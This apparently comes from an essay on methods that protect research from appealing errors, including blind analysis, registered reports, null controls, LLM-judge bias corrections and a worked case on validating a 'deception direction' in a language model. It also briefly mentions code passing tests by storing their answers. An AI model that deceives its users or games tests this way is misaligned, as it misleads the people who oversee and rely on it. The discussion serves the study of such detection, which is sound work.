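Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, had people rate statements twice. The first time, some rated how interesting each statement was and others rated how true it was. Everyone then judged the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. The four experiments had 103, 99, 68 and 89 people. The researchers focused on the false statements, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In the second experiment, people judged the following shares of these false statements to be true.

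| First rating | Well-known topic, new | Well-known topic, repeated | Obscure topic, new | Obscure topic, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 46% | 56% | 55% | 67% |
| Truth | 46% | 43% | 51% | 56% |

Repetition made falsehoods about both well-known and obscure topics more believable to people who had first rated how interesting the statements were. For people who had first rated how true they were, repetition had this effect only on obscure topics. Both groups believed 46% of the new falsehoods on well-known topics, so asking about truth doesn't seem to have made people more sceptical of everything. It may have prompted them to remember that the cheetah is the fastest land animal before the false claim about the leopard became familiar.

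The second experiment only estimated what people were likely to know, and the difference between well-known and obscure topics could have been due to chance. The third and fourth tested each person's knowledge and found the difference more reliably. In the fourth, the benefit was still there after two days. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) tried the method on news headlines with 575 people and also found a smaller effect of repetition.

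Wanting to be right is apparently not enough to catch an appealing error. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes experiments in which Brashier and colleagues offered people a $1 bonus for accuracy. The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem truer, remained even when the researchers kept reminding people about the money.

The main limitation of asking "is this true?" is that it only helps people who know something relevant. A new theory is like an obscure statement in that the reader has no stored answer to check it against. It may still help to ask whether each of the theory's assumptions is true, since some may be familiar.

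### Sleeping on it

The evidence for waiting before rating an idea is indirect. In the diary study, writers' enthusiasm for their aha ideas had faded six months later, and an anagram that people solved ten seconds before reading a claim barely affected how true they thought it was. But no writers in the diary study rated their ideas for the first time after a wait, so it doesn't show that waiting makes a first judgement more accurate. The effect of repetition can also last for weeks, so waiting is a poor way to counter a repeated slogan. Waiting probably helps most when a passing mood is the problem, and it has little downside if the decision isn't urgent.

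### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

All of these methods rely on people resisting the appeal of a conclusion. Blind analysis instead hides the conclusion from them until they can no longer influence it.

Suppose theory predicts that a measurement will be 10.0, and a physicist gets 10.4. The physicist looks for mistakes, finds one, corrects it and gets 10.1. That seems close enough, so the physicist stops looking. If the first result had been 10.0, the physicist would not have looked at all. Every correction may be valid, but deciding when to stop by looking at the answer biases it towards 10.0.

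MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel-winning physicist, want scientists in other fields to borrow the physicists' solution. The procedure has four steps:

1. A computer program, or a person who takes no part in the analysis, alters the data and keeps a record of how. As Stanford News (2015) explains, the alteration can be random noise, a secret shift in the values or a scrambling of the labels, so that nobody knows which group received the treatment.
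2. The analysts use the altered data to find bugs, decide which measurements to exclude and choose their statistical methods.
3. They agree that the analysis is finished and that they will accept whatever comes out.
4. Someone reveals the alteration, and the analysts see the real result.

According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), an analysis isn't fully blind if the group changes any step after seeing the result.

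The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab used two layers of blinding. It measured how fast muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory by only two or three parts per million, so a small unconscious adjustment could have determined whether the new result looked like a discovery.

*Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) describes the first layer of blinding. Before each run, someone set the clock that timed the measurements wrong by a secret amount, in a range of 25 parts per million. Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency, and they revealed it only after the collaboration had unanimously decided that the analysis was ready.

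The second layer kept the analysis groups from copying one another. In *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), each group chose a phrase, and a program turned it into a hidden shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. If one group's shift was +10 and another's was −7, their answers would differ by 17 parts per million even if their real results were identical, so neither could adjust its work to match the other's. When every group had finished, they switched to a common shift and compared results. They removed that shift and corrected the clock only after deciding to publish.

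Blinding seems to have caught an appealing error in at least one case. In 1981, William Fairbank's group published evidence that tiny niobium spheres could carry a third of an electron's charge. This would have been sensational, because quarks have charges in thirds but nobody had ever seen one alone. According to *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides from UBC, the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding unknown random numbers to the charges and repeating the work. When the group subtracted the random numbers at the end, the fractional charges had disappeared. The second analysis also used new data, so blinding may not be the only reason for the change.

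Blinding doesn't catch every kind of error. If a detector reads 2% too high, the result will still be 2% too high after analysts remove the hidden shift. A hidden shift suits measuring a quantity, but *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* notes that physicists don't use one to test whether an effect exists. For that, they can develop the analysis on simulated data or on events that fail the selection rules.

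It is also hard to stay blind. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024) calculates part of the theoretical value of muon g-2. Two or more groups worked independently without knowing the blinding factors, and a script inserted the final numbers into the manuscript. The paper says this "guarantees that no bias was involved". But after referees raised concerns, the team revised its procedure, knowing the results of the old analysis but not those of the new one. It also added some uncertainties after unblinding. These changes may well have been improvements, and the paper is open about them, but the guarantee no longer holds in full.

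### Deciding before the results

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results, so a dull result can't keep it out of the journal. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

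If unpublished failures were the only explanation, they would have to be extremely common. Suppose 44 of every 100 ordinary studies support their hypothesis and journals publish all 44. For 96% of published papers to be positive, journals could publish only about 2 of the other 56 studies, leaving about 97% of the failures unpublished. It seems more likely that several causes contribute. Researchers may adjust the analysis in an ordinary study until the result is positive, and they may choose the registered format for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less publication bias and fewer false positives explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much.

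With preregistration, a weaker version of the registered report, researchers publicly record their plan but no journal promises to publish the outcome. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. It didn't find fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors in the preregistered studies, but those studies more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed.

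Fixing a prediction in advance is still useful, because a correct prediction is better evidence when its author couldn't have adjusted it afterwards, as with the coin tosses and Mercury's orbit. But somebody has to compare the plan with the paper, and the plan has to be more specific than "The feature will be related to honesty", which almost any result would fit.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blinding as an alternative when researchers can't foresee how their data will look. One person manages the data and hides the outcome while another designs the analysis. The analyst can then respond to a strange distribution or missing values without knowing which choice would give the more exciting result.

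### Controls, second teams and proof checkers

A null control runs the same analysis on something that cannot have the claimed effect, such as a dead salmon or a fully randomised copy of a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls for interpretability, such as randomising only one part of a model to see whether that part matters, or using a partly trained copy to see when an effect appears. Such controls are much easier to run in interpretability than in most sciences, because researchers can copy a model and randomise it, which they cannot do with a patient's brain. The paper's randomised control for probes eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

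A null control shows what result a method gives when there is no real effect. It can't reveal a mistake in the data, but involving someone else can help. In an essay printed alongside MacCoun and Perlmutter's, Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann describe publishing a charming finding that people with noble-sounding German surnames, such as Kaiser (emperor), were more likely to become managers. Newspapers around the world reported it. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn asked for the data, repeated their analysis and got the same result, then tried a better method and found no connection. Silberzahn and Uhlmann agreed that he was right and published a correction with him.

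Silberzahn and Uhlmann gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine didn't. The median estimate was that darker-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but individual estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the other direction to a very strong effect. The teams rated one another's methods before seeing one another's results, which is a good way to judge a method because an appealing conclusion can't influence the rating.

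All 29 teams relied on the same ratings of skin colour, so an error in the ratings would have affected every answer. Independent replication collects new data instead. It is the most expensive of these checks and catches the most kinds of error, provided the second team doesn't copy mistakes in the first team's method.

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. A researcher writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the previous ones. It rejects a proof with a gap, however elegant the argument is. But the program verifies only the statement that somebody wrote down. Suppose a programmer tries to show that a sorting program works by proving that its output is always in increasing order. A program that deletes everything and returns an empty list also satisfies that theorem, because the statement doesn't require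 the output to contain the same items as the input. Somebody still has to read the statement and its definitions carefully, and a pleasing formulation could mislead them at this step. Likewise, a theorem about the safety of an AI system is only as useful as its definition of "safe".

### Correcting model judges

When researchers have a model judge each pair of answers in both orders, they usually count a changed verdict as a tie. This check doesn't catch a preference for long answers, because a judge with that preference will pick the longer answer both times and appear reliable.

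*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured which contradictions remain in a model's judgments after the order of the answers is swapped. Llama-3.1-70B judged answers from many models. In 23.3% of pairs, its scores for the individual answers disagreed with its choice between them, as when it gave one answer 4 out of 5 and the other 3 but preferred the second. It also contradicted itself in 15.2% of groups of answers, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

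Wang and colleagues reduced these figures to 14.9% and 4.4%. They had the judge score on a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each, instead of taking only the most likely one. For comparisons, they combined its probabilities from both orders of the two answers. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties, because two answers that both score 4 count as a contradiction if the judge prefers one in a direct comparison, and finer scores seldom match exactly.

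A judge that always chose the longer answer would be consistent but biased. Wang and colleagues report that their method also raised agreement with human-verified comparisons, by 1.2 to 6.9%, so it did more than reduce contradictions. But another of their ways to settle ties uses perplexity. If judges already favour text that is predictable to them, as experiments on self-preference suggest, this method could strengthen that bias while making verdicts more consistent.

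The direct way to control for length is to compare answers of equal length. When researchers rewrote wrong answers to make them appealing, this control removed most of the extra judging errors. Training a judge to discount length is riskier because the judge can overcorrect.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove such biases from inside a reward model. To find the direction that represents length, they averaged the model's internal numbers for padded answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference. They then subtracted the part of each answer's numbers that lay along this direction before the model gave its score:

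corrected numbers = original numbers − (amount along the length direction × length direction).

The correction greatly reduced the length bias without noticeably harming accuracy, and similar corrections worked for hedging and the order of answers. After the hedging correction, the models preferred a plain answer when they had ranked the answers correctly and a hedged one when they had ranked them wrongly, as a user would want. But the method didn't work well for the tendency to agree with the user or for preferences about particular models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues suspect that these are mixed with real signs of quality, so no single direction captures them.

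A reference answer lets the judge compare a response with something other than its own impression. It isn't enough by itself, since GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis for the Polish exam and still gave high marks to judgments that the examiners failed. Reference answers probably work best when the answer is short, such as a number, and the judge has little room to grade leniently.

When the answer is a computer program, researchers can check it by running it. Polished comments don't change the program's output, so style can't affect the verdict. But the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, and a program could pass three tests by storing their answers.

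Where none of this is possible, researchers can at least measure the bias. Suppose a judge prefers model A's answers to model B's 55% of the time. The researchers have a third model rewrite B's answers in A's style without changing the content, and they check that the content stayed the same. If the judge now prefers A only 47% of the time, style accounts for more than A's whole lead.

### A worked case

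Suppose a team finds a direction in a language model's internal numbers that seems to activate when the model is about to deceive someone. A simple classifier that uses only this direction correctly labels 90% of 200 conversations, half of which are deceptive. The strongest examples are chilling, and everyone on the team wants to publish.

First, the team should write down exactly what they are claiming. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends declaring which questions an explanation is meant to answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The team might be making any of three claims here, and each needs its own test. "Ends" in the table means the team stops making the claim, even though it could still be true.

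| Claim | Test | Result that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction can flag deception | 1,000 new conversations | It does no better than a classifier that reads only the words |
| Training taught the model to represent deception | Ten randomised copies, and honest conversations about lying | The copies score within 10 points of the model, or the direction is just as active in the honest conversations |
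| The model uses the direction to deceive | Suppress the direction, then suppress random ones | Deception falls no more than with a random direction |

The team should choose the figure of 10 points before running the control. They should also repeat the whole procedure on each copy, including the search for the best direction. Otherwise, the real model has had many chances to produce a good score and each copy has had only one.

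Suppose the copies average 84%. The detector's original 90% is 40 points above chance but only 6 points above an untrained network. With 200 conversations, the margin of error is between 6 and 7 points, so the gap could easily be luck. With 1,000, the margin would be about 3 points, so the gap would probably be real but still too small to meet the team's own standard. Either way, the team would have to drop the claim about what training taught the model. The detector might still be useful, as long as it beats the classifier that reads the words.

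The honest conversations about lying may be the most revealing test. A model that summarises a spy novel or explains how fraud works will produce many of the same words as a model that deceives its user. If the direction is just as active in the honest conversations, the team has found a direction for the topic of lying rather than for deception.

People outside the team should decide which conversations are deceptive without seeing how active the direction was. Otherwise, they may label a borderline conversation deceptive because the direction was highly active. They can also read sets of sentences that most strongly activate this direction, mixed with sets for random directions, and describe what each set has in common. If they mention deception just as often for the random directions, the chilling examples aren't evidence that this direction tracks deception. A colleague keeps the key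 until the team has finished its analysis and agreed to report the result.

The suppression test is harder to interpret. If the model deceives just as often after the team suppresses the direction, it may have a second route to the same behaviour. The team then can't claim that the model relies on this direction or that the direction plays no part. To find out, they have to look for the other route and suppress both. Finally, a different team should write its own conversations and repeat the successful tests on another model.

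### What the checks cost

The checks that one person can do alone take little time. In the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues, people took 5.6 seconds to rate whether a statement was true and 4.1 seconds to rate how interesting it was. Researchers have also tested these checks more directly than others against appealing errors, including false insights, welcome conclusions and repeated claims. The checks reduced these errors but usually didn't eliminate them, and none of the experiments tested elegant theories.

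The stronger procedures have hardly been tested in that way. Fairbank's charges are a suggestive case, and the rates of positive results fit the idea that registered reports remove some false findings, but neither shows that a procedure is especially good at catching appealing errors. MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves say researchers should treat the value of blinding and preregistration as an open empirical question. The case for these procedures is mostly logical, because analysts can't favour a result they can't see, and a method that gives the same result on a random network can't support a claim about training.

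They also take more time and effort. A registered report has to wait for reviewers before data collection starts, and Silberzahn and Uhlmann warn that putting many teams on a single question uses a huge amount of resources and won't be the best choice for many research problems. Blinding requires somebody who knows the secret and therefore can't do the analysis. In *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025), neither the person who wrote the blinding program nor the person who kept the password could do the analysis. The physicists also rehearsed the whole procedure on a different measurement, which they took in 2022 and unblinded in May 2023.

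Losing one analyst may be a serious burden for a small team. Researchers also have little incentive to adopt a method that makes desirable results harder to get, as MacCoun and Perlmutter point out. A journal or funder could change that by asking for the blinding key or the null control before looking at the finding.
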